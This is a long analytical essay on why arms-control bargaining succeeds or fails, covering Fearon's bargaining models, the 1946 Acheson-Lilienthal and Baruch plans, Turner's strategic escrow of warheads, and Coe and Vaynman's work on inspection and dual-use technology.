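Fearon's main historical case is the early Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union both expected to deal with each other for decades, which should have helped them cooperate, but they raced instead. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista concluded that most American officials in the 1950s preferred an unlimited race to any agreement they could conceivably reach. If so, there was no bargaining range. Fearon thinks that President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, did see the race as costly but expected better terms later. Dulles wrote in June 1955 that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely. This gave the United States its greatest bargaining power, he added, and "this is a power which should not be cheaply relinquished."

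The memo is good evidence that Dulles wanted to hold out, but weaker evidence that a long shadow of the future was the reason. He stressed that the Soviet Union would tire first, and a less patient man might have said the same. Evangelista also argues that the American military chiefs did not regard the race as costly and could block concessions.

Fear of cheating was also an obstacle, as Fearon acknowledges. The Soviet Union refused inspections on its territory in the 1950s, and the American government said that disarmament would be unenforceable without them. The two countries spent six years negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests, and disagreed mainly about how many inspections to allow and how to conduct them. In 1963 they settled for a partial ban, under which each could detect violations from outside the other's territory and respond by resuming its own tests. Satellites later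 made it possible to monitor limits on missiles, but the two sides still had to agree on the terms. In the talks that produced the SALT I agreements of 1972, the main disputes were about how many anti-missile systems each side could have, where they could go and which offensive missiles to count.

Trade talks show similar delays. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, governments made the key concessions just before the American president's authority to negotiate ran out. In the later Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let such deadlines pass three times while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. Fearon thinks governments bargained so hard because they expected the result to bind them.

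He also compares agreements by how long the parties expect them to last. Border settlements normally last a very long time, and Russia and Japan have gone without trade, investment and good relations for decades because neither would give way over the Kuril Islands. Factions in a civil war may fight for years over a constitution. Central banks that want to steady a currency for a few months usually agree quickly. This pattern fits the model, but borders and constitutions differ from currency deals in many other ways. Fearon admits that leaders' patience is hard to measure and offers only a rough comparison.

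Lisa Blaydes tried to measure the effect of patience in a 2004 article on the oil cartel OPEC, *Rewarding Impatience*. In its model, a state that cares less about the future can get a better deal when enforcement follows bargaining. The condition for enforcement suggests why. Suppose that cheating goes unnoticed for three periods, with 6 to share and the same payoffs as before. A state with a discount factor of 0.9 will keep any deal that gives it at least 2.1, while one with a discount factor of 0.7 needs at least 3.6. An even split of 3 each would fail, so the patient state has to offer more. The statistical evidence is less secure. Goodrich (2006), in *A Comment on ‘Rewarding Impatience’*, found and corrected computing errors in the OPEC results, and Blaydes (2006) replied in *‘Rewarding Impatience’ Revisited*.

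### What states would fight over in a custody deal

A custody deal has many terms of this kind. The host of the store would have police and soldiers nearby if the arrangement collapsed. If a release needed a unanimous vote, any member could block it, while under majority rule the larger bloc could outvote its rivals. States would also have to agree on when each of them would stop work. If they all stopped on the same day, the leading state would keep its advantage, but if the others caught up first, it would lose that advantage before it got anything in return. Where the technology has civilian uses, they would have to divide the electricity, computing time or profits. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over voting and timing in 1946, when they discussed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy.

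The features that would make custody reassuring also raise the stakes in these disputes. A store that can't be moved, voting rules that no member can change and a treaty without an end date all help convince states that the arrangement will last. They also mean that a state that accepts a poor deal will have to live with it. Fearon argues more generally that states may find it harder to agree on how to build an international institution the stronger they expect it to be.

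The leading state may have another reason to wait. If it expects to pull further ahead, as Dulles did, each year without a deal harms it less than it harms the others and may even improve its terms. The others can see this and may try to catch up to make waiting worse for the leader. Both sides would then speed up the race that custody was supposed to stop.

Agreeing to short, renewable terms would lower the stakes. In the example with a $400 prize, a five-year deal would reduce the prize to about $157. Fearon finds that states settle sooner when they have less time to enjoy the gains. But a short term also weakens enforcement. If cheating goes unnoticed for three years, a state can cheat throughout the last three years of a five-year deal and lose nothing, unless it wants the deal renewed. If it expects renewal, the first set of terms matters for longer than five years. *Reelection and Renegotiation*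 (2016) studies talks in which the first agreement is the starting point for any later one. A store would probably work this way, since the members would be reluctant to move hundreds of warheads to another country every five years.

Side-payments look more promising. Fearon's model allows only two deals, but in the example the side that gets $70 a year could pay the other $20 a year, leaving both with $50. In standard models where the bargainers know each other's payoffs and can propose any division, they usually agree at once, however patient they are. The paying side could break a promise to pay yearly, but it could instead make a single payment of $200 at the start, which would be worth the same.

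Private information can bring the delay back. A government that needs a large payment to accept foreign guards on its soil can't prove this by saying so, and may have to hold out instead. When waiting does it little harm, it has to hold out longer to be convincing. Economists have found narrow conditions under which this problem disappears as delay becomes less harmful: only one side can make offers, only the other has private information, and both know that a deal would benefit them. Governments may also find it hard to prepare new offers, because each one has to satisfy ministries and interest groups at home.

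The parties could instead choose an obvious equal split. Schelling called such solutions focal points, meaning outcomes that people settle on because they stand out and each expects the other to choose them. Equal terms would also be easier to enforce between equally strong states, as the example with 6 to share showed. The difficulty is that states can be equal in several ways. Suppose that A has 1,000 warheads and B has 400:

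| Equal rule | A keeps | B keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Each deposits half | 500 | 200 |
| Each deposits 300 | 700 | 100 |
| Each keeps 200 | 200 | 200 |

A would probably prefer one of the first two rules and B the third, and each could call its choice fair. Equal splits work best where the parties already agree on what to count. The superpowers did not agree on this in the SALT I talks. Precedents can help, and Fearon thinks that long-standing institutions produce more of them than one-off negotiations do.

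When many states negotiate, they can threaten to go ahead without one that holds out. France and Germany repeatedly raised this possibility when Britain slowed negotiations over the Single European Act, a treaty on the European Community's common market. States negotiating a custody scheme could put similar pressure on a small state that wanted a share of the benefits. They could hardly use the threat against one of the main rivals, because a store that left out a large arsenal would not end the race.

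### A longer future when power is shifting

Fearon's two-stage model assumes that neither side grows stronger over time. If one side does, a long future can prevent agreement for a different reason, because the declining side has more years of worse terms to fear. Fearon makes this argument in his account of preventive war. Tingley tested it in a laboratory by varying how likely the players were to keep dealing with each other.

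Seventy-two students played in pairs. In each round, player A offered player B a share of a prize worth one point. If B refused, each lost 0.2 points and the computer held a lottery, whose winner got the whole prize in every round until the pairing ended. A had a 30% chance of winning the lottery in the first round and a 70% chance from the second round on. After each round, the computer decided at random whether the pair would continue, with a 30% chance of continuing for half of the students and a 70% chance for the other half. Each student played a series of 11 opponents and then repeated the series. Students were paid $1 a point for one of the two series, picked at random.

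If the game has a 70% chance of continuing, fighting in the first round is worth about 2.13 points to B. Even if A offers the entire first prize, taking it and then accepting A's later terms is worth only about 1.56, so B should refuse every offer. If the chance is 30%, fighting is worth 0.8, and B should accept any first offer of at least about 0.73. The theory thus predicts no fighting when the game is likely to end soon and certain fighting when it is likely to last.

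In the second series, when the students had some experience, B refused these proportions of first-round offers:

| Size of offer | 30% chance of continuing | 70% chance of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| All offers | 51% | 63% |
| 0.5 or more | 45% | 61% |
| 0.7 or more | 35% | 61% |

The difference across all offers is only suggestive (p = 0.08), but it is clear for generous offers (p < 0.01). The overall figures understate the effect because many players in the short game offered too little. Their average offer in the second series was 0.63, so B often had good reason to refuse. Players who expected a longer game made higher offers on average but were still refused more often. Tingley mentions that McBride and Skaperdas, working independently with a different model, also found that a longer future could make outcomes worse.

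The students' choices were far from the theory's all-or-nothing predictions. In the first series, the overall refusal rates were almost the same in the short game (55%) and the long one (54%), so the students seem to have needed practice to see the danger of a long future. National leaders may have more experience of shifting power, but unlike the students, who played 22 times, they rarely get to replay the same crisis. The experiment also gave each pair only one kind of deal to accept or refuse, so it does not test whether patient states hold out longer when choosing between agreements that would both last.

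## The case for international ownership: the atomic plans of 1946 and warhead escrow

Repeated dealings can hold states to a limit on weapons only if each state can detect another's breach and respond before it becomes decisive. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, the first detailed American plan for the international control of atomic energy, concluded that inspectors could not give such warning while nations ran their own uranium mines and reactors, and proposed handing these to an international authority. Half a century later, Stansfield Turner proposed a much more limited measure, in which the nuclear powers would keep their warheads but store them far from their missiles.

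### Why the planners rejected inspection

Early in 1946, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants for a plan. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government electricity agency, chaired the group, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was its leading scientist. In March, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Barnard, Oppenheimer, Thomas and colleagues, 1946) concluded that inspection could not give reasonable security if nations ran dangerous plants themselves and had only promised not to make bombs.

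Their main reason was that power reactors also produce plutonium, so an inspector can see what a national reactor makes but has to guess what the government will do with it. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, describes the consultants' other objections. No single checkpoint was reliable enough, so inspectors would have to follow the material through every stage from the mine to the finished product. This would take many foreign inspectors, and the consultants expected Americans to resent them as much as people in other countries would. The inspectors would also need to know as much as the scientists they were watching, and few good scientists wanted to be policemen. Finally, each nation would suspect the others of cheating and so have a reason to start its own secret programme.

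The proposed Atomic Development Authority would therefore own the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and the plants that made bomb material, and do all the research on atomic explosives. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* left safer work to nations under licence, including most research and some power reactors. The Authority would "denature" the reactors' fuel, contaminating it so that nobody could easily use it in a bomb. The Authority needed its own research partly for security, because the consultants thought that a body that only policed would soon know too little to recognise a new route to a bomb.

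### Warning and balance

If nations may mine uranium, a mine can be illegal only because of its purpose. Under the plan, any uranium mine or plutonium reactor not run by the Authority would be illegal, whatever its stated purpose. The consultants called the opening of such a mine a "red light". Other states could act on it without waiting for proof that someone meant to misuse the ore. Schelling later similarly advised choosing terms that make a breach easy to see.

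Even under international ownership, someone would have to find any secret mines. The consultants thought this was manageable because uranium seemed to occur in few places and a programme running from mine to bomb would be too big to hide. Wu points out that prospectors later found uranium where nobody had expected it in 1946, and that 25 years later nobody had shown that denaturing worked. The Soviet bomb test of August 1949 also surprised most American intelligence officers. The United States had no surveyors on Soviet soil at the time, so their surprise is weak evidence of how much a working Authority would have noticed, but it does show that a programme of that size could escape notice from outside.

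A government could also seize one of the Authority's own plants, since every plant has to be on some country's territory. The consultants proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles to keep a "strategic balance" among nations. If the Authority had ten similar plants, all in one country, that country's government could take over the whole industry in a day. With one plant in each of ten countries, a government that seized its own would have only a tenth of the capacity, and the other nine countries would have the rest. This reduces the gain from acting first, which must be small to meet Fearon's condition for a self-enforcing settlement.

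The balance depends on how the ten countries are divided between blocs. If five belonged to each of two rival blocs, a collapse would leave both equally able to make bombs, whereas in 1946 only one bloc had any bombs.

The Authority would hold no finished bombs, so anyone who seized its plants would still have to make them. According to Wu, the consultants thought it would take about a year to make enough bombs to pose a serious threat. One of them imagined a dictator in "Ruritania" who sent soldiers to throw the Authority's staff out of a plant. The other members would ask what had happened to their people, get no satisfactory answer, and go to war with ordinary weapons, bombing the plant first. Bernard Baruch, who took over the plan that spring, thought the other states might have only three months' warning. If they needed six months to establish the facts, agree and mobilise, they could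 act in time with a year's warning but not with three months'.

### Who is exposed at each stage

The consultants had not wanted to write about the transition because they feared a schedule would imply distrust of the Soviet Union, but Acheson's committee insisted that they do so. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, pointed out that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and now relied on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. If the Americans gave up the bomb in a single step, the Soviet Union would be the stronger power. General Leslie Groves, who had run the project that built the bomb, wanted stages clear enough to show where Americans would stand if someone double-crossed them.

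An added section of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* separates the steps that have to come first from those that governments could arrange as they liked. The table sets out the sequence and what each side could lose if the plan then collapsed.

| Step | What the United States would have given | What the Soviet Union would have given | Who is more exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks at the United Nations | Some theory, almost no practical know-how | Nothing | The United States, slightly |
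| Survey and control of raw materials | Access to its ore | Access to its ore and its territory | The Soviet Union |
| Transfer of plants and bombs | Its monopoly | Its chance to build a bomb of its own | The United States, more with each transfer |
| Full operation | All national control | All national control | Whoever is slowest to respond to a seizure |

The consultants were unsure how much time the first step would save a rival. They thought it might be a year or so, or nothing significant. The second step worried the Soviet government more. Foreign surveyors would search the country for uranium, and whatever they learned about mines and laboratories could later help someone choose bombing targets.

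The plan made the survey the Authority's first major task but left open when the United States would stop making bombs. The consultants assured American readers that if the effort collapsed during the transition, the United States would be in "a favorable position", because the working plants would still be on American soil. A Soviet reader could conclude from the same sentence that the Americans would lose little by walking out after the survey. The American concession was also easier to reverse, since the United States could resume making bombs after foreigners had learned where the Soviet Union's mines were.

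Henry Wallace, the American Secretary of Commerce, made this objection at the time. He wrote that the Soviet Union's only two cards were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe the arrangement as a hidden American veto.

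Smaller exchanges might have shared the exposure more evenly. For example, the Authority could have taken over one American plant for each Soviet region it surveyed. An earlier State Department plan, which the Americans showed the Soviet government in Moscow in December 1945, did let one stage begin before the previous one had ended. But with so few plants and bombs in existence, each American handover would have been large.

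### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Baruch, a rich and widely admired financier, to present the plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch did not intend to be a "messenger boy" for Acheson and Lilienthal. When he addressed the commission on 14 June 1946, he kept the Authority they had proposed but changed how it would control mines and what would happen to a state that broke the rules.

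After mining companies objected to international ownership, Baruch's team gave the Authority "dominion" over raw materials, which let nations and private firms keep running mines under its rules. Baruch also demanded free access for inspectors, though the consultants had hoped to need them much less. These changes weakened the consultants' warning system because, if national mines were legal, the existence of one would no longer be a sign of danger, and inspectors would again have to find out where the ore went.

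Baruch's main addition was punishment, which he wanted to be "immediate, swift, and sure" for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants. The Security Council would decide on it, and the five permanent members would have no veto. Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups had unanimously opposed the idea. Lilienthal conceded that their own plan was only a warning device, but the groups argued that absolute security was unattainable.

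Baruch argued for removing the veto because a violator might have bombs before the council had finished debating. His critics, who included Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann, thought the veto hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whatever happened in the council, and the UN Charter already recognised a right of self-defence against armed attack.

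The critics were probably right, because a veto could block a vote but could not stop countries from going to war. Punishing the Soviet Union would have meant fighting it, and each government would still have had to decide whether to do that. The United States had itself wanted a veto in the Charter so that other countries could not order American forces into a future war. Baruch was now asking the Soviet Union to accept a similar risk in a council where the United States had more support.

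### The Soviet alternative

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June with a plan that put disarmament first. States would sign a treaty against making or using atomic weapons and would destroy all existing weapons within three months. Each government would punish violators under its own laws. Two committees would work on exchanging scientific information and on ways of checking compliance. The plan kept the veto.

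Gromyko's order of steps shifted the risk to the United States, the only country with atomic bombs. It would have had to destroy them before anyone had a right to look for a secret Soviet programme. Truman wrote to Baruch in July that the country should not throw away its gun until it was sure that the rest of the world could not arm against it.

In 1947 the Soviet Union specified that it would allow periodic inspections of declared plants, but it did not want inspectors stationed permanently in any country. Its proposals contained almost nothing about undeclared plants. Under these rules, inspectors could have checked whether a Soviet declaration was correct but not whether it was complete. The IAEA later faced the same problem in North Korea.

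### How the talks ended

Gromyko told a committee in July 1946 that his government could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts". In October a committee of scientists found no technical reason that control would be impossible, but declined to judge whether it was politically possible. At the end of the year the commission voted on a report based largely on the American plan, and Baruch then resigned.

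| Date | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|
| December 1946 | Atomic Energy Commission, first report | 10 for, none against, the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining |
| September 1947 | Atomic Energy Commission, second report | 10 for, the Soviet Union against, Poland abstaining |
| Summer 1948 | Security Council, approval of all the reports | Soviet veto |
| Autumn 1948 | General Assembly, approval of the majority's plan | 40 for, 6 against, 4 abstaining |

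In March 1947 the Security Council had sent the first report back for more work. By May 1948 the commission had reported an impasse, and the Assembly's vote later that year was not binding. The Assembly suspended the talks in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet test. OSTI's *international control*, a page of the US Department of Energy's history of the bomb, calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947.

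### Why no deal emerged

The talks may have failed over the order of steps, since each side's plan required the other to take the first serious risk. The Soviet press, in its first detailed attack on Baruch's plan, asked why the United States could go on making bombs through most of the transition. In 1947 the delegates could not agree on what "destruction" of a bomb meant. The Americans cared most about who would control the fuel inside it, and the Soviet delegate would not discuss control separately from destruction.

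But the order of steps cannot be the whole explanation, because Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. In December 1945 the Soviet government had also accepted the principle of working by stages, in return for a close link between the commission and the Security Council. A fairer schedule might have removed an objection, but Stalin would still have had to agree to stop a programme he had already ordered.

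The American lead made delay attractive to both sides. Groves thought that Soviet industry was too crude to copy the American project and that the country lacked good uranium. One American war plan assumed the monopoly would probably last until 1956. A government that expects its lead to last loses little by holding out, as Dulles argued about the arms race in 1955. The Soviet leaders knew much more about their own programme and could expect to negotiate as equals once it succeeded. The Americans were wrong to think time was on their side, partly because the Soviet Union kept its progress secret.

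A state about to lose its lead may also consider preventive war, and some people in the United States and Britain recommended one. In 1949 the military writer George Eliot proposed an ultimatum that the United States would bomb Soviet atomic plants unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, this never happened because the United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and poor information about targets, the public was tired of war, and the Soviet army could have occupied much of Europe. In Fearon's terms, war had a high cost and an uncertain result, so the failure to agree led to a race instead.

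Secrecy was a separate obstacle. Stalin did not want foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union, and Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given the Americans enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet state's survival. The Soviet position changed in public. According to the historian David Holloway, in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn warned his government in October 1946 that it appeared to oppose verification altogether. Within weeks Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, and he approved a proposal for special inspection bodies. But Stalin gave up nothing by making these statements, and the inspections his diplomats offered the next year were narrow.

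The remaining explanation is that neither government meant what it said. Zaidi and Dafoe think that by mid-1946 both were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Holloway reads the Soviet cables similarly. Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely and argued over wording, but this doesn't mean they thought an agreement was possible or even desirable.

Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". Gromyko was describing distrust as well as bad faith. If Stalin was sure that the Americans would keep their bombs whatever they signed, he had good reason to refuse even if he would have preferred a world where nobody had any. Truman could have reasoned the same way about Stalin. An insincere government and a sincere one that expected the other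 side to cheat would have made similar proposals, so the proposals can't show which kind each government was.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that there were more than enough causes to produce the failure. In their view, clearer thinking in Washington would probably not have helped, and success would have required very different circumstances, such as equal military power on both sides or a Soviet Union content to be the junior power.

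Other writers give more weight to individual choices. Wu thinks the American negotiators relied too much on a technical plan and paid too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed. She suggests Baruch's stubbornness over the veto may have lost him a chance to bargain, and she cites a Soviet amendment of 1947 that would have let the control body work under its own rules. Baruch had left by then, so his successors would share the blame. The historian Shane Maddock argues that Baruch designed the plan as an "obvious propaganda ploy". Vladislav Zubok, a historian of the Soviet Union, has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating towards the United States.

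The best-supported claim is that Stalin wanted his own bomb, because he committed scarce resources to it before the talks began. The evidence that no Soviet leader could have accepted international control is weaker. Zaidi and Dafoe admit that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones, and that the episode is a single case. Nobody can rerun it with a different schedule, negotiator or Soviet leader.

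### Turner's strategic escrow

Turner wanted to avoid negotiations of this kind altogether. In *A New Nuclear Triad*, a 1998 article, he complained that treaties were too slow and left out too much. The START II treaty would limit the United States and Russia to 3,500 long-range warheads each by the end of 2007, but it counted only warheads mounted on missiles and aircraft. With another 3,500 in reserve and 3,000 shorter-range warheads, the United States would still have 10,000.

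Turner called his alternative "strategic escrow". In the version in *The Dilemma of Nuclear Weapons in the 21st Century* (Turner 2001), the United States would remove about 1,000 warheads from missiles without waiting for a treaty and store them at least 300 miles away. Russian observers at the storage site would count the warheads going in and out but would have no power to stop them. If Russia did the same, the two countries could repeat the process until each had only about 1,000 warheads outside storage, which he thought would take four or five years. Eventually eight nuclear powers might have perhaps 200 warheads each, all in escrow.

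Turner's scheme avoids much of what divided the delegates in 1946, because it needs no international authority, no vote on punishment and no search of any country's territory. A president can lower the readiness of weapons without asking the Senate to ratify anything. The country that moves first also risks very little, because it still has thousands of warheads ready and can take the stored ones back. Turner had a precedent in 1991, when the United States unilaterally reduced the readiness of its short-range nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union did the same nine days later.

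However, escrow is easy to reverse. Turner estimated that putting the weapons back together would take three or four days. That would give diplomats some time, but the consultants of 1946 had counted on a year, about a hundred times as long. The observers would also know only what was in the store, not how many warheads its owner kept elsewhere.

Turner described the risks as "nil", which is reasonable for the first 1,000 warheads but not for the last. While each side has missiles at sea, a rival gains nothing by taking its warheads out of storage a day early. Once every known warhead is in storage, a day's lead could matter greatly. If both sides need four days to rearm and one starts a day before the other, the early starter has the only working weapons for one day and knows where its rival's warheads are.

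Turner answered that nuclear weapons deter in very small numbers and that no attack goes perfectly, so no president could count on escaping retaliation. This is persuasive if some warheads are hidden or well protected, but less so if they are kept in a few stores whose locations the other side's observers know. Turner also suggested moving parts of the warheads to still more remote places, which would lengthen the delay. He wanted the United States to build any missile defences it found necessary, but an imperfect defence would worry a rival with 200 warheads much more than a rival with 10,000.

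### Schelling on rearmament and command

Schelling had described the same difficulty for a world that had abolished its weapons. In *The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament* (1962), he argued that disarmament changes a state's military potential but does not remove it, because people still know how to build weapons. A war could therefore begin with a race to rearm. He thought such a world would be stable only if states were about equally ready to rearm, so that none would be in great danger if it started rearming a little late.

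A simple calculation shows why equal readiness matters. Suppose one state secretly begins to rebuild its bombs and a rival begins to rebuild its own as soon as it notices.

| First state needs | Rival needs | Rival notices after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 12 months | 1 month | First state alone has bombs for 1 month |
| 12 months | 12 months | 6 months | First state alone has bombs for 6 months |
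| 6 months | 12 months | 1 month | First state alone has bombs for 7 months |
| 12 months | 6 months | 1 month | Rival has bombs 5 months earlier |

Quick detection does little to help the rival in the third row, because that rival rebuilds too slowly. It would be safer if it began rebuilding before it was sure that anyone had cheated, and if both sides think this way, a rumour could start the race. The first state in the last row has little reason to begin. The consultants of 1946 planned to spread the Authority's plants among nations, which would have made readiness more equal. But they expected American engineers to keep an advantage in experience for some time, which would have left the Soviet Union closer to the third row.

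Schelling compared other crises with the summer of 1914. In a passage from *Arms and Influence*, reprinted by the blog Isegoria in *The worst military confrontation* (2026), he describes how railways and army reserves made mobilisation difficult and dangerous to stop once it had begun. Rearmament could work the same way, because a government that paused to show good faith would fall behind if its rival did not pause too.

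An international force could in theory stop the race by threatening whoever started it. In *Strategic Problems of an International Armed Force* (1963), Schelling warned against expecting much success in finding an ideal strategy for such a force, since finding one was hard enough for the United States, Britain or the Soviet Union. He also left open who would command it. It would need a political body at the top and an executive below it, but nobody had decided how much freedom the commanders would have. He wrote that distrustful politicians might copy the Roman senate during Hannibal's invasion and appoint generals who took charge on alternate days.

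The dispute over the veto in Baruch's plan was partly about this problem, since without a veto the majority could turn the force on a state that usually lost votes. Skobel'tsyn expected in 1946 that any international control body would in reality "probably" be American. The consultants had avoided the problem by giving their Authority no bombs and leaving any war to its members' own armies. Turner avoided it by leaving the warheads under the command of the governments that owned them, which could therefore take them back.

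## Can inspectors see enough without exposing a state's defences?

Turner's observers would have counted warheads at the entrance to a storage site and learned little else. The search planned in 1946 worried the Soviet government more, partly because it could have helped an enemy choose bombing targets. Coe and Vaynman think this kind of fear is the main reason arms control is so rare. Inspectors who see enough to be sure a state is keeping its word may also see enough to help an attacker. If that is the obstacle, better inspection methods could remove it. Others think rivals refuse inspection because they don't want a deal.

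### How much monitoring a deal needs

In Coe and Vaynman's model, state A worries that state B will arm. In each period, A either makes B an offer on the issues they dispute or takes costly action against it, such as an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up. If A makes an offer, B decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept. If B accepts, it then secretly decides whether to try to arm. An attempt costs k and succeeds with probability λ, in which case everyone can see the result. If it fails, A detects the attempt with probability τ, which is higher when inspectors are present.

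Without a deal, state B tries to arm because it would get better offers if it were stronger. Both sides expect this, so B gains nothing by hiding its intentions. It keeps inspectors out because what they learned would help state A in a war. A state that refuses inspection is therefore not necessarily hiding a weapon.

Under a deal, B gives up arming in return for better offers. Let S be the surplus, meaning the amount by which the deal leaves the two sides together better off than they would be without it. This is the most that A can use to reward B. Let N be the value of a war to B once it is armed, and V what B gets if A catches and punishes it. B has no reason to cheat if

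δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(N − V) − k.

The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance that B loses it, either because an attempt succeeds and becomes obvious or because it fails and A detects the attempt. The right side is B's expected gain from an attempt, minus the cost.

Suppose the disputed issues are worth 1 in each period, or 10 in total with a discount factor of 0.9. War would be worth 5 to A and 3 to B now, but 8 to B if it were armed. Each attempt to arm lowers B's payoff by 0.1 and has a 20% chance of success. Without a deal, A attacks, because letting B keep trying would leave A with about 4.9. A deal saves the 2 that war would destroy, and it can hold if A detects at least 31% of failed attempts.

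If A's satellites and spies can do that, B never has to admit an inspector. If they can't, a second condition applies. Let O be the value of a war to A while its inspectors have access, and C what B gets if the deal collapses after it has expelled them. A could use what its inspectors have learned to attack. B could throw them out and arm openly. The deal has to give each side at least as much as it could get by breaking it, which is possible only if

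1 + δO − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)C] ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

The 1 is the value of the current period, and the right side is everything the two have to share. In the example, O can rise from 5 to about 6.1 before the deal fails.

Whether a deal exists depends on how fast O rises as monitoring improves. The table assumes that A can detect 10% of failed attempts without inspectors, and that each additional 10 percentage points of detection shifts a fixed amount of the value of war from B to A.

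| Value shifted per ten points | Least detection that deters B | Most detection that is safe | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | No limit | Yes |
| 0.2 | 37% | 66% | Yes |
| 0.5 | 65% | 32% | No |

In the first row, inspectors learn nothing militarily useful. Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal is then always possible, however tempting the weapon is and however slowly A would respond. With perfect monitoring, A would learn of B's attempt immediately and respond as fast as it would have without a deal, so the deal leaves A no worse off.

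This result applies better to limits on building weapons than to custody. Coe and Vaynman assume that B can add only a little to its strength in one period, whereas a state that seized a common store could arm itself in an afternoon. They also assume that the deal doesn't weaken A's ability to respond, but it might if A had put its own warheads in the store. Their model does fit Schelling's point that low limits can reward cheating, since a limit of zero weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of 100.

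### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, attribute the obstruction to Saddam Hussein's fear of being overthrown. The inspectors wanted to enter his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to question the Special Security Office, which was responsible for concealing that work. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the office also protected him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

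The tapes are good evidence because the speakers were not trying to persuade foreigners. Many American officials took the refusals as proof that Iraq had weapons, a mistake we would expect from the model. It is less clear that safer inspections would have prevented the war. Coe and Vaynman argue that thorough inspection was possible, since the American-led Iraq Survey Group established the truth after the invasion. But by then Iraq's government had fallen. The United States had also been trying to overthrow Saddam, so he had reason to doubt that it would leave him alone even if he proved he had no weapons.

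Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and spies could count them. The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces, which they could expand quickly using conscripts and civilian aircraft factories. France wanted inspections. Britain resisted, partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low, which the head of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". He and his colleagues worried that inspections would reveal the shortage to allies as well as enemies, and that France would then stop relying on Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

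The superpowers saw early that inspections could expose their defences. A 1951 CIA estimate noted that freer inspection would make it harder for the Soviet Union to conceal weapons but would expose more American secrets. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles with extensive inspections, and the Soviet Union refused the inspections. American officials privately doubted that they could accept such inspections themselves. By the time of SALT I, satellites could count missile silos, and the two sides agreed on limits that needed no inspectors.

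The three rivalries account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, adjusted for inflation. Coe and Vaynman use this figure to show how much arming has gone uncontrolled and how widely their explanation might apply. It doesn't mean that fear of inspection caused that share of arming, since they show only that the problem arose at some point in each rivalry. Some of the American proposals in their Cold War evidence were also insincere. The United States sometimes proposed inspections it would have considered unsafe for itself, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse and take the blame.

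### When weapons resemble civilian technology

The physical nature of a weapon affects how closely inspectors have to look and what else they see. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) classifies 24 technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and how widely the armed forces and the economy use them. The second feature matters because inspectors of a widely used technology will also see many other things.

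| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: several agreements | Warships, aircraft and tanks: agreements that rely on spying or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner the "dead zone". Their main example is anti-satellite weapons, which the superpowers tried three times to limit between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the American Space Shuttle to count as a weapon. The Americans denied that it was one but struggled to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that close inspection of satellites would reveal too much about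 other military systems. The only agreement in the dead zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, had serious verification problems.

Nuclear technology is as hard to interpret as satellites, and this was the main reason the 1946 consultants rejected inspection of nationally run plants. But governments usually keep nuclear plants separate from their other secrets. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial knowledge from the country's reactors. They raised no wider military objection, and they saw that inspections could reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

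Vaynman and Volpe also offer a different account of SALT I. In 1964, Soviet space rockets and military missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch pads. On this account, these differences made the missiles easier to recognise, and better cameras had little to do with it. Both explanations fit Coe and Vaynman's model, because better cameras and more distinctive missiles would each let a state detect more without inspectors. But the second suggests governments could make a deal easier by building their weapons to look different from civilian equipment.

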